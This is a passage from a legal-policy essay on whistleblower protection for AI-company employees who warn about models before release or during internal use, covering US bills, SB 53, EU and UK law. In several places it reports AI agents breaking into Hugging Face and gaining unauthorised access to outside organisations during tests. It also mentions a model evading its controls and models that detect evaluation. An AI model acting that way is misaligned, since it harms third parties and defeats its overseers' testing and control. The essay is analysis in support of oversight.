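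The bill's remedies also leave gaps for employees of AI companies. In self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee has not fully earned. The bill also doesn't provide the early injunction that California offers, or protect the immigration status of employees who need their employer to sponsor a visa. Gitau and colleagues would add all three protections, along with fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

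No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive the rights in the bill, and an employer could not require arbitration before the employee sought relief. Senator Grassley's office linked the bill to a 2024 letter in which he questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements.

The bill would have only partly helped Daniel Kokotajlo. Its ban on retaliation covers former employees, so it would have been illegal for OpenAI to cancel his equity for making a protected report to Congress. But the bill does not protect public criticism, which the clause he refused to sign would have forbidden.

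The bill also would not stop companies from asking employees to sign broad promises of silence. Gitau and colleagues point out that such a promise can deter employees from reporting even if no court would enforce it, because they may not know their rights or may not want a legal fight. They recommend copying a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, which regulates US financial markets.

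### Must the company have failed to respond?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies raise concerns, supports the bill but wants Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". In the nonprofit's July 2026 analysis, Gitau and colleagues argue that these words would make an employee prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The law for federal government employees requires proof only of the danger. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to need years to settle what it means. Until then, an employer could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection.

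This objection is somewhat overstated. The bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that they are reporting an AI violation, so an employee would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But they would still need good grounds for believing it, and they might not know what the company had done. A tester who reports that a model helps with weapons may never hear that another team has built a filter or that executives have postponed the launch.

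The wording limits protection to cases in which the company has not done enough. The argument for this is that a company should have a chance to act before an employee goes to the government. Developers test models to find dangers, and a careful developer will find many and fix most before release. If the law protected immediate outside reports of every finding, agencies could receive a stream of warnings about faults engineers were already fixing, and confidential details would leave the company for little benefit.

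That is a reasonable aim, but the bill applies the same definition to reports inside the company. Suppose a tester finds a danger and emails a manager within hours. The company has not had time to respond, so it has not yet failed to do so. Read literally, the bill would not protect the email, even though the email gives the company its chance to act. A court might read the bill more broadly, but a tester deciding whether to send the email could not count on that.

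New York normally requires employees to try raising the issue with a supervisor first, and it protects that internal report from the start. If Congress wants companies to have the first chance to respond, a rule like New York's would serve that aim with less damage than the current wording.

### What would change from training to release

The effect of the "failure to respond" condition depends heavily on timing. During training, the bill would help most with reports about security, because the condition does not apply to vulnerabilities. An engineer who reported that someone might steal a state-of-the-art model would not have to show that the theft could lead to a catastrophe, but the company could argue that a half-trained model is not yet state-of-the-art. Staff could also report a federal crime, such as the possession of child abuse images in the training data. General state laws often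 cover such reports already, but the federal bill would add double back pay.

Someone who finds during pre-release testing that a model helps with biological weapons would not have to show that more than 50 people might die, or that the same help is unavailable in textbooks. The company would naturally answer that it is still working on the problem. That answer weakens as the launch approaches, and is weakest once managers have decided to release the model without a fix.

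Under the bill, an employee who had warned the government before the break-in at Hugging Face would have a good claim if OpenAI had already heard the concern and dismissed it. An employee who noticed the weakness and went straight to the government would have a weaker claim, because OpenAI would not have had a chance to respond.

The bill does not limit "use" to use by customers, so it would also cover models that run only inside the company. An employee could report, for example, that managers had ignored signs that an internal coding model was evading its controls. The condition that the company failed to respond is hardest to meet in the early stages, before user complaints and the company's replies create a record of what it knew and did.

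### Reports that a developer broke state law

The only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law, but most of the rules written for frontier developers are in state law. If a developer skipped a safeguard promised in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, an employee who reported the breach would not be reporting an "AI violation". To use the federal law, the employee would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

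State law would fill part of the gap. The bill does not displace state protections, so an employee in California could still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but without the federal remedies. A colleague in another state might have no protection for reporting a breach of California's rules. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the definition to include state laws on AI. They accept that this would add legal complications, but note that the federal law would otherwise protect less than some states already do.

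### Section 113 of the House draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which was still a draft in August 2026. In June, a House committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

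Section 113 of the draft covers the same people and recipients as the Senate bill and has the same remedies and ban on waivers. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and omits security vulnerabilities and dangers. Under that definition alone, an employee who found poorly protected model weights would have to identify a federal rule that the company had broken.

Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, which may make it much broader. Those paragraphs cover substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, regardless of how the employer responded. They also cover violations of "any law", which Gitau and colleagues read as including state law, and protect employees who refuse to obey an unlawful order. If courts applied all this to private companies, section 113 would solve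 several of the problems Gitau and colleagues find in the Senate bill.

A company could object that a private engineer cannot make a disclosure under rules written for government staff. The employee has the better argument, because government staff already have that protection and the cross-reference would add almost nothing if it covered only them. Congress could avoid the dispute by listing dangers in section 113 itself.

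The draft would also place more federal duties on developers, and employees could report violations. Large frontier developers would have to follow a published safety framework and undergo audits twice a year. Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million would have to report critical safety incidents, which include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as one if the model was above the compute threshold. In that case, an OpenAI employee in any job could have reported a failure to disclose it.

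These duties would expire three years after the draft became law unless Congress renewed them. The framework duty might not begin until the end of the first year, so it could last only two years. Section 113 would not expire, but employees would have far fewer violations to report once the duties ended.

### Would the draft displace the state laws?

Section 121 would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not apply to laws of general application or to rules about what happens at or after deployment.

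The general whistleblower laws of California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York would therefore survive, but state duties that specifically concern training or testing before release probably would not. The whistleblower sections of the frontier AI laws in California, Connecticut and Illinois are harder to classify. A state could argue that they regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it develops models. The company could reply that they apply only to AI developers and protect warnings about development. A court might let a state enforce its protection for warnings about a released model but not for the same warnings made before release.

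Internal use may or may not count as deployment. Most of the draft treats a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Section 121 has its own definition, which requires the developer to make the model "available for use" but does not specify to whom. A state could argue that a model counts as deployed once the company's employees start using it, which would save state rules on internal use.

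Safety staff in California have the most to lose from section 121. Before a model is released, SB 53 may be the only state law that protects them when they report a danger that does not involve a violation. If section 121 blocked that protection, they would have to rely on the disputed cross-reference in section 113. Safety staff in Illinois and New York would still be protected because their states' general whistleblower laws cover reports of dangers.

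## Do European and British laws reach work done before release?

European and British laws cover work done before release in part. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but lawyers disagree about how far that Act applies to a model before release. British law mostly avoids this problem because it protects reports of a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the developer has broken no rule. French law goes beyond the EU minimum in a similar way. Whether an engineer is protected when raising an early warning may therefore depend more on the country they work in than on the wording of the AI Act.

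### The Directive and Article 87

The EU's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An engineer who loses a job in Paris therefore sues under French law, which may offer more protection than the Directive requires but not less.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, data protection and network security. AI is not on the list, but the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*).

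This protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the European Commission held that the Directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's AI Office also started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

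Some reports about AI arguably qualified for protection even earlier. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites an argument by Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that the Directive's coverage of product safety might already include certain AI concerns. The Directive's coverage of other areas of law is still useful for early warnings. For instance, an engineer who finds patients' medical records in a training dataset can report a breach of data protection law, which applies both during training and after release.

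A whistleblower's report about the AI Act must also concern one of the Act's rules, and some of those rules do not apply yet. According to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026), a July amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply.

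National laws also vary in quality. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu cites a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several member states, in what people could report and in the measures against retaliation. The website recommends that anyone considering whistleblowing get legal advice first.

### Who can report, and how early

The Directive protects a much wider range of people than the American AI laws do. It covers employees in any role, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. Former staff qualify, and so do job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. A server engineer whom California's SB 53 does not cover would have the same rights in the EU as a safety tester.

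Employees of outside evaluators can also report breaches they see at a developer, because a report can concern another organisation that the person deals with through work. The protective measures also extend to companies that the reporting person works for or owns, so an evaluation firm could itself have a claim if a developer cancelled its contract because one of its testers had gone to a regulator.

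People can go directly to an authority without reporting internally first, though member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach and there is no risk of retaliation. Employees who suffer retaliation have an easier burden of proof than under most American statutes. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

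The Directive's material scope is narrower, because it protects only reports of breaches. But these include potential breaches that "are very likely to occur", and the reporter needs only a reasonable suspicion. Suppose a tester learns in March that managers intend to release a model in May without a risk assessment that the AI Act requires. The tester can report this straight away in the EU, whereas protection in the American states would be uncertain because the violation has not happened yet.

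A technically lawful act can also be a breach if it defeats the "object or the purpose" of the rules. For example, a developer might label a model a research project indefinitely while its engineers use it every day to build commercial products. An employee could argue that this defeats the purpose of the AI Act even if the label satisfies the Act's wording.

These provisions help most when a release is close and the employee can identify the rule the company is going to break. Early in training, there may be no release date and no plan to break a rule. Protection then depends on whether the AI Act imposes any duties at that stage.

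### Two readings of the research exemption

Article 2(8) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

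On a strict reading, the EU AI Act does not cover most early warnings. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a "provider", the company that owes the duties, as one that places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from these definitions that the duties to test a model, document it and report serious incidents may not apply until release. It blames legislators for having a finished, static product in mind. If that is right, an engineer who reports dangerous training practices before release is not reporting a breach of the Act.

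The opposing reading is based on the Act's duties. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and the Act expressly includes risks that stem from a model's *development*. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations. A company usually knows this before training ends, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance.

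The Commission takes the broader view that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and that the duties apply throughout, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in its guide *Generally Speaking* (2025). The voluntary code of practice for developers goes further. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

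For a model that the developer intends to release, the broader reading seems stronger. It is hard to see why the Act would require notice of a model still in training if the Act did not cover training at all. But the Commission's view does not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has not ruled on the question.

The threshold for these duties is also a tenth of the one in the American state laws. Jared Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, but those models may still fall under the European rules.

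### Models that stay inside the company

Models that a developer never releases, or that its staff use for months before release, are harder cases. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Pistillo, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when internal use begins. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, a model also counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act would therefore cover the model behind a coding assistant that staff in a Paris office used every day, even if no customer ever saw the assistant.

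Pistillo also thinks the exemption for scientific research is narrow, because science must be the model's *sole* purpose. To separate science from product development, he borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals, which treat small, controlled laboratory experiments more leniently than work to develop or scale up a product. A model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would probably be exempt, but work to make the company's chips run more efficiently would not. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science, such as the particle collider at CERN, is done on a huge scale.

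The main difficulty for this argument is that the same recital says the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A developer could say that this describes its internal coding model exactly. An employee could reply that a model that helps build the next commercial release is essential to that product. This reply becomes more persuasive as AI does more of the developers' research.

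If only staff in San Francisco use the model, the developer has not supplied it for use in the EU, but Pistillo argues that the Act may still apply if staff in Europe use the model's output. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

### The dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

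The Commission may soon have to choose between these readings. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both cases. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. The requests cover security, among other matters. Lawyers objected that the Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption.

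The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission told Bloomberg it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter expected proceedings to open in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

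The Commission could argue that the agents ended up acting in the real world, and that the exemption does not cover real-world testing. That argument looks weak because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The definition suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents in a closed environment.

The models' status may give the Commission a better argument. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the OpenAI agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that the company had not released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, testing it was no longer work done before release. That argument would not cover the unreleased model, though, and Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal-only research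 model had the broadest confirmed role. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Employees can be protected despite this uncertainty, because the Directive covers anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and fell within its scope. Suppose an OpenAI engineer in an EU office had warned the AI Office in November 2026 that the company's test environments were still insecure. Even if a court later held that the exemption covered the tests, the engineer could point out that the Commission itself had thought the Act might apply, which would make the engineer's belief hard to call unreasonable. But if the Court of Justice adopted the strict reading, people who reported later could no longer rely on this argument.

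### Britain's test of likely danger

Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its whistleblower rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996 and apply to every industry.

Section 43B of that Act protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is that someone's health or safety "is likely to be" endangered. The danger need not come from illegal conduct, and danger to one person is enough. The section does not distinguish between a model in training and a model on sale.

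In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a future breach of a legal duty is "likely" only if it is more probable than not. If the same test applies to future danger, it could exclude some of the most serious warnings about AI. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance that a model will help someone cause mass deaths, which is alarming but far from probable. The researcher's best answer is that the law only requires that people are likely to be *endangered*, not that they are likely to be hurt, and releasing the model would almost certainly expose people to at least a small risk. A tribunal could accept that argument, but it might also decide that a remote risk is not what Parliament meant by danger.

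Section 43B also protects reports that someone has broken, or is likely to break, a legal obligation, whichever country's law imposes it. An engineer in London could therefore have some protection for reporting that Google was about to breach the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53.

The whistleblower's report has to contain facts. Telling a manager that "this model isn't safe" would probably not qualify, but giving them test results that show what the model does could.

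British law protects "workers", which includes employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. Courts have extended this protection to former workers. Unlike the Directive, it does not cover volunteers, most job applicants or people who are genuinely in business for themselves. A tester at an outside evaluation firm counts as that firm's worker and can sue it for retaliation, but usually cannot sue the developer.

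A worker can report to the employer or, if someone else is responsible for the problem, to that person. Reports to outside bodies must meet stricter conditions. A worker can report to a "prescribed person" on a government list, but must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that the information is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and members of Parliament. In 2025 it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, although its staff may be the best qualified to understand a report. A disclosure to the press can be protected if it is reasonable in the circumstances, but normally the worker must already have told the employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

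Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. The clause that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign would not have been enforceable in Britain against a protected disclosure, though it could still have applied to ordinary criticism.

### An engineer in Paris and an engineer in London

Suppose a developer has offices in Paris and London. Six weeks before a launch, an engineer in each office finds that the new model often tells people with heart attack symptoms to rest and wait until morning. The company has carried out every assessment the AI Act requires. It has recorded the fault, given it a low priority and kept the launch date. Each engineer emails the test results to a manager, hears nothing, writes to an outside body and is dismissed.

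The Directive alone would give the Paris engineer little help, because the company has not breached the AI Act and is not about to. The engineer might argue that the model breaches product safety or consumer law, but it is unclear how well those rules fit advice from a chatbot. French law offers more protection. The Directive allows member states to protect more than it requires, and France's main whistleblower statute, the 2016 law known as Sapin II, protects good-faith reports of a threat or harm to the public interest. Since a 2022 amendment, the threat does not have to be serious. The engineer could write directly to the Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, without telling the manager first.

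A colleague in Berlin would be worse off, because Germany's 2023 whistleblower law, like the Directive, protects reports of violations and abuses of the rules. The colleague would therefore have to rely on the uncertain argument about product safety.

The London engineer has a good claim under section 43B, because the fixed launch date and the test results make it reasonable to believe that someone's health is likely to be in danger. The email to the manager qualifies. For the outside report, a member of Parliament is probably a safer choice than the Health and Safety Executive, which covers dangers to the public from work activities but may not cover bad advice from software.

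The two engineers' positions differ more if they find the fault six months earlier, during training, when the company has set no launch date and may still fix it. A half-trained model can still be a *threat* to the public interest, so the Paris engineer still has a claim, although the company will say that the warning was premature. The London engineer now has to show reasonable grounds for thinking that danger is likely, which is difficult when nobody has decided to release the model.

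In France, the dismissal would be void and the engineer could get the job back, unless the employer proved that the report was not the reason for it. In Britain, the dismissal would be automatically unfair, with no limit on compensation, but only if the report was the main reason for it. That test is harder for employees to meet than the contributing-factor rule in SB 53. The London engineer can, however, ask a tribunal within seven days to order that their pay continue until the case is decided, if the claim looks likely to succeed.

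## Should a warning about an unreleased model be protected?

There is a good case for protecting employees who warn about an unreleased model if they have concrete evidence and take it to someone who can keep it confidential. Courts and agencies have developed tests for early warnings in other industries, but those tests work better for likely harms than for a small chance of a very large disaster, which worries many AI researchers.

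Predictions are difficult for the law to protect because investigators cannot check them the way they can check a report of something that has already happened. An investigator can find out whether a company falsified a test result, but whether a model will help someone make a weapon after its launch depends on what managers, customers and criminals do later. A law that protected every prediction could turn any argument about a product into a whistleblower case, but if it protected none, employees would have to wait until somebody had broken a rule or been hurt before they could safely speak up.

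### Violations that have not happened yet

The more generous test for predicted violations comes from *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a decision by the Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board. Parexel tested drugs for manufacturers at a unit in Baltimore. In 2006, Kathy Sylvester, a manager, and Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, told superiors that colleagues had entered false times for tests on patients. Parexel fired both within five months, and they filed claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law that Trevor Murray used against UBS. A Labor Department judge dismissed the claims, partly on the ground that any fraud on shareholders was "speculative" until a regulator took action.

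The review board, which hears appeals from those judges, reversed the decision. It held that the law protects a complaint about a violation "about to be committed" if the employee reasonably believes the violation is likely. The belief must rest on facts the employee knows, but the employee "need not wait until a law has actually been broken".

The employee must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience, so expertise can make a claim harder to win. The board cited a court that accepted a belief as reasonable partly because the employee had little education, and suggested that a legal expert might face a higher standard. A senior safety researcher should likewise expect to be compared with other safety researchers.

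The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia and the Carolinas, took a stricter view in *Livingston v. Wyeth Inc* (2008). Mark Livingston managed training at a Wyeth plant that made vaccine components. In July 2002 he warned that the plant would miss a deadline for training its staff, and that telling auditors otherwise would mislead the Food and Drug Administration. Wyeth dismissed him that December, days after he threatened to have police remove the head of human resources from a staff party.

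Two of the three judges ruled against Livingston. Sarbanes-Oxley covers conduct that an employee reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation, and they read the present tense to mean that the violation must have already happened or be in progress. Livingston's fears depended on what the majority called a "chain of speculation": the plant would have had to miss its September deadline, fail to agree on an acceptable plan for closing the gaps, and then lie about it.

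The third judge thought the case should go to trial. He read the evidence as showing that a superior had threatened to fire Livingston unless he withdrew his criticism, and that the plant had already missed several internal deadlines. Livingston could therefore reasonably have believed that a cover-up was under way.

Suppose an AI tester hears managers agree to leave a bad result out of next month's transparency report. The tester can report the plan now under the review board's test, because the omission is likely, but under the Fourth Circuit's test the company can answer that it hasn't published anything yet.

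Both rulings are less secure than they once were. The Fourth Circuit relied on *Jordan*, its own earlier decision about racial harassment. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Fourth Circuit Reverses Itself*, *Jordan* required evidence "that a plan was in motion" before an isolated incident could support a reasonable belief that a violation was in progress. In 2015 the full court overruled *Jordan* to the extent that it conflicted with the court's new decision in *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau Corp* (FindLaw, 2015). But *Boyer-Liberto* was about discrimination law and did not address the argument about the present tense.

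In *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013), the Third Circuit adopted the review board's standard of reasonable belief and added that an employee does not need facts to support every element of a fraud. However, it did so under Chevron deference, a doctrine that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, as the D.C. Circuit's *Lissack v. Comm’r* (2025) explains, so judges now have to interpret the statute themselves. They may still agree with the agency, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Lissack* when it reexamined some tax whistleblower rules without deference and upheld them.

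Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by expressly covering violations that are likely to happen, much as the EU's whistleblower directive does.

### How likely, how soon and how grave

Many early warnings about AI concern a danger but no violation. For these warnings, the usual American test is whether the report reveals a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase from the law on federal employees.

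A 1978 Senate report gave two examples that courts still quote. An employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment is not protected, because the complaint is too general. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, because the engineer has identified a particular defect and does not have to show that anyone has been hurt.

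In late 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post and a congressional aide that underfunding had left her with too few officers to keep the public safe. The government removed her the following July. In her case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit listed three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how grave it would be. The first two help show whether the danger is specific, and the third helps show whether it is substantial. The court added that a danger should not qualify if it could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions".

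The Federal Circuit applied these factors in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Chambers had said that accidents were increasing on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. This statement was protected because she had named a place, a cause and a result that was already happening. Her statement that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected, because the figure alone did not show a danger.

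A warning can be protected before any harm has started. The court wrote that employees had also succeeded by describing "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". In one of its examples, a designer of body armour warned that the mines soldiers would face were much more dangerous than the ones the armour had to withstand. Another employee objected to a *proposed* transfer of safety management for nuclear shipments to people without the right training, though the court in that case decided only that the complaint could go ahead.

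The armour designer is in nearly the same position as someone testing a model before release. Both compare what a product will face in use with what its makers have prepared it for.

A danger can also be substantial without threatening many people. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, considered a complaint that linked specific security failings at a hospital to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened medical staff. The Board found the prospect of bodily injury serious enough to count as a substantial danger.

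These rulings do not bind a California court interpreting the similar phrase in SB 53, "specific and substantial danger". But there is little case law on AI, so a judge would probably look at them.

### What nuclear law adds

Nuclear law shows that protection can begin long before a technology is in use. According to the Department of Labor Administrative Review Board, the main federal statute protects employees who tell their employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refuse to take part in one, or testify to Congress. Companies need federal permission to build a reactor, and federal quality rules cover its design and construction. An inspector who reports a faulty weld can therefore be protected years before the reactor contains any fuel.

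The nuclear statute also protects other actions that serve its purposes, but courts require these to concern safety "definitively and specifically". For a time, the review board applied the same requirement to people who reported fraud under Sarbanes-Oxley. The board dropped it in Sylvester's case because the requirement came from the nuclear statute's broad wording and had no basis in Sarbanes-Oxley.

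The Department of Energy (2025) lets its contractors' employees report a substantial and specific danger even if no one has broken a rule. They can also refuse work that they reasonably fear could cause serious injury to themselves or others, if they have first asked the contractor to correct the problem. A similar right would help an AI engineer ordered to run a risky experiment with monitoring switched off.

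Like a nuclear inspector who reports a faulty weld, an employee who warns about an unreleased AI model can do so before it causes harm. The inspector can usually cite a technical specification that the weld fails to meet. Few such specifications exist for an unfinished AI model, so the employee has to show from test results why the model is dangerous.

### A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths

Suppose a tester estimates a 1% chance that, if the company releases a model with its current safeguards, someone will use it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, but by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. The table compares this case with two others. All the numbers are invented.

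| Danger | Chance of harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Is harm more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a weapon | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | No |
| Failure of one patient's monitor | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Failure of a hospital system | 90% | 49 | 44.1 | Yes |

A test based only on the likelihood of harm would protect a warning about the patient's monitor but not one about the attack, even though the attack's expected toll is more than 160 times as high.

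SB 53 uses a different test for catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The number most naturally refers to the casualties if the disaster happens, rather than the expected casualties. On that reading, the hospital failure is too small to count, but the attack is large enough.

A 1% chance is probably "material", though this is less clear because the law doesn't define the word. A material risk is normally one that matters to a decision, and no airline would fly a plane that had a 1% chance of crashing. "Foreseeable" should mean that the tester can explain how the attack would come about, even if the attack is unlikely.

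The tester must also show a "specific and substantial danger", which is harder. The company would quote the Federal Circuit on "improbable conditions". The tester's best answer is to describe the danger as a defect that already exists. In the Senate's example, a reactor with an inadequate cooling system might run for years without an accident, but the engineer can still report the defect. Similarly, a safety filter that fails in 40 of 100 tests is already defective, even though an attack is only a possibility.

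The tester can add that the court listed gravity as a separate factor and set no minimum probability. A judge who took "improbable" literally might still reject the claim. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the law's wording will discourage people from reporting AI risks because those risks are so hard to calculate.

The estimate gets smaller the earlier the tester makes it. If there is only a 50% chance that the company will release the model without better safeguards, the chance of an attack falls to 0.5% and the expected toll to 50. If the model is also only half trained, and there is a 40% chance that the finished version will have the same ability, the figures fall to 0.2% and 20. Each added uncertainty makes the warning look more speculative.

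But the company controls some of these steps. It would be odd if an employer could defeat a claim by saying that it might still fix the problem, when the warning was meant to persuade it to do so. It would be fairer to judge the danger by assuming that the company will carry on with its current plans.

The tester would need evidence for each step. Useful records would show which version of the model gave dangerous help, how often it did so, and how much that help added to what an attacker could find elsewhere. They would also show which safeguards the company planned to use, how those safeguards performed in tests, and when the company intended to launch the model. The 1% figure would still be a judgement, so the tester should be able to explain how they reached it and whether qualified colleagues had reached similar estimates.

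An employee's warning can be protected even if some colleagues disagree with it. The Federal Circuit asks whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts *could* reasonably reach the same conclusion. AI cases will need a standard that allows for disagreement. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the risk of society-wide harm is decades away, while others think such harm could come within months.

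The tester can qualify for protection more easily if managers plan to skip a safeguard that the company's published framework promises. Under the review board's approach, the tester would then have to show that the violation was likely, not that the attack was.

### The case for covering development and internal use

The strongest reason to protect warnings made before a model's release is that the company can still prevent the harm by repairing the model or by delaying or cancelling the launch. It has fewer options after release, and if it has published the model's weights, it cannot take back the copies.

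The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, warns that if employees cannot speak up safely, companies may face few checks on irresponsible development until someone has been harmed. The bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, argued that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious risk, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it.

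Bommasani and colleagues defend acting on predictions more broadly. They argue that evidence for policy should include simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, as well as observed harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode.

Researchers were discussing the early internet's security weaknesses by the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were built in and hard to remove.

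This is good evidence for dealing with warnings early, but weaker evidence for whistleblower protection, because some of the researchers had published their concerns openly. A closer comparison in the same report is the energy industry, where companies' own documents described the risks of climate change, so insiders had information that outsiders needed. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They do not endorse any particular bill, but they suggest that legislators consider protecting reports of risks that involve no breach of the law.

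Insiders may also be the only people who can tell that a test is unreliable. Models can often detect that someone is evaluating them, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so an evaluation may understate what a model will do in real use. The person who ran the test might have good reason to doubt a reassuring published score.

The case for protecting warnings about a model's internal use does not depend on a future release. Someone can steal an unreleased model, and a model can damage outside systems from within the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If protection began only at release, an employee who foresaw such an incident would have no protection for reporting it. The company could also delay protection indefinitely by keeping the model in-house.

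### Objections and replies

Few people in the AI debate openly oppose protecting early warnings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the early version of SB 53, although that version covered every employee of a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model. The lack of opposition before one hearing does not prove that the industry agreed, but most of the objections below come from courts and employers in other fields, or from supporters who want to limit the law's side effects.

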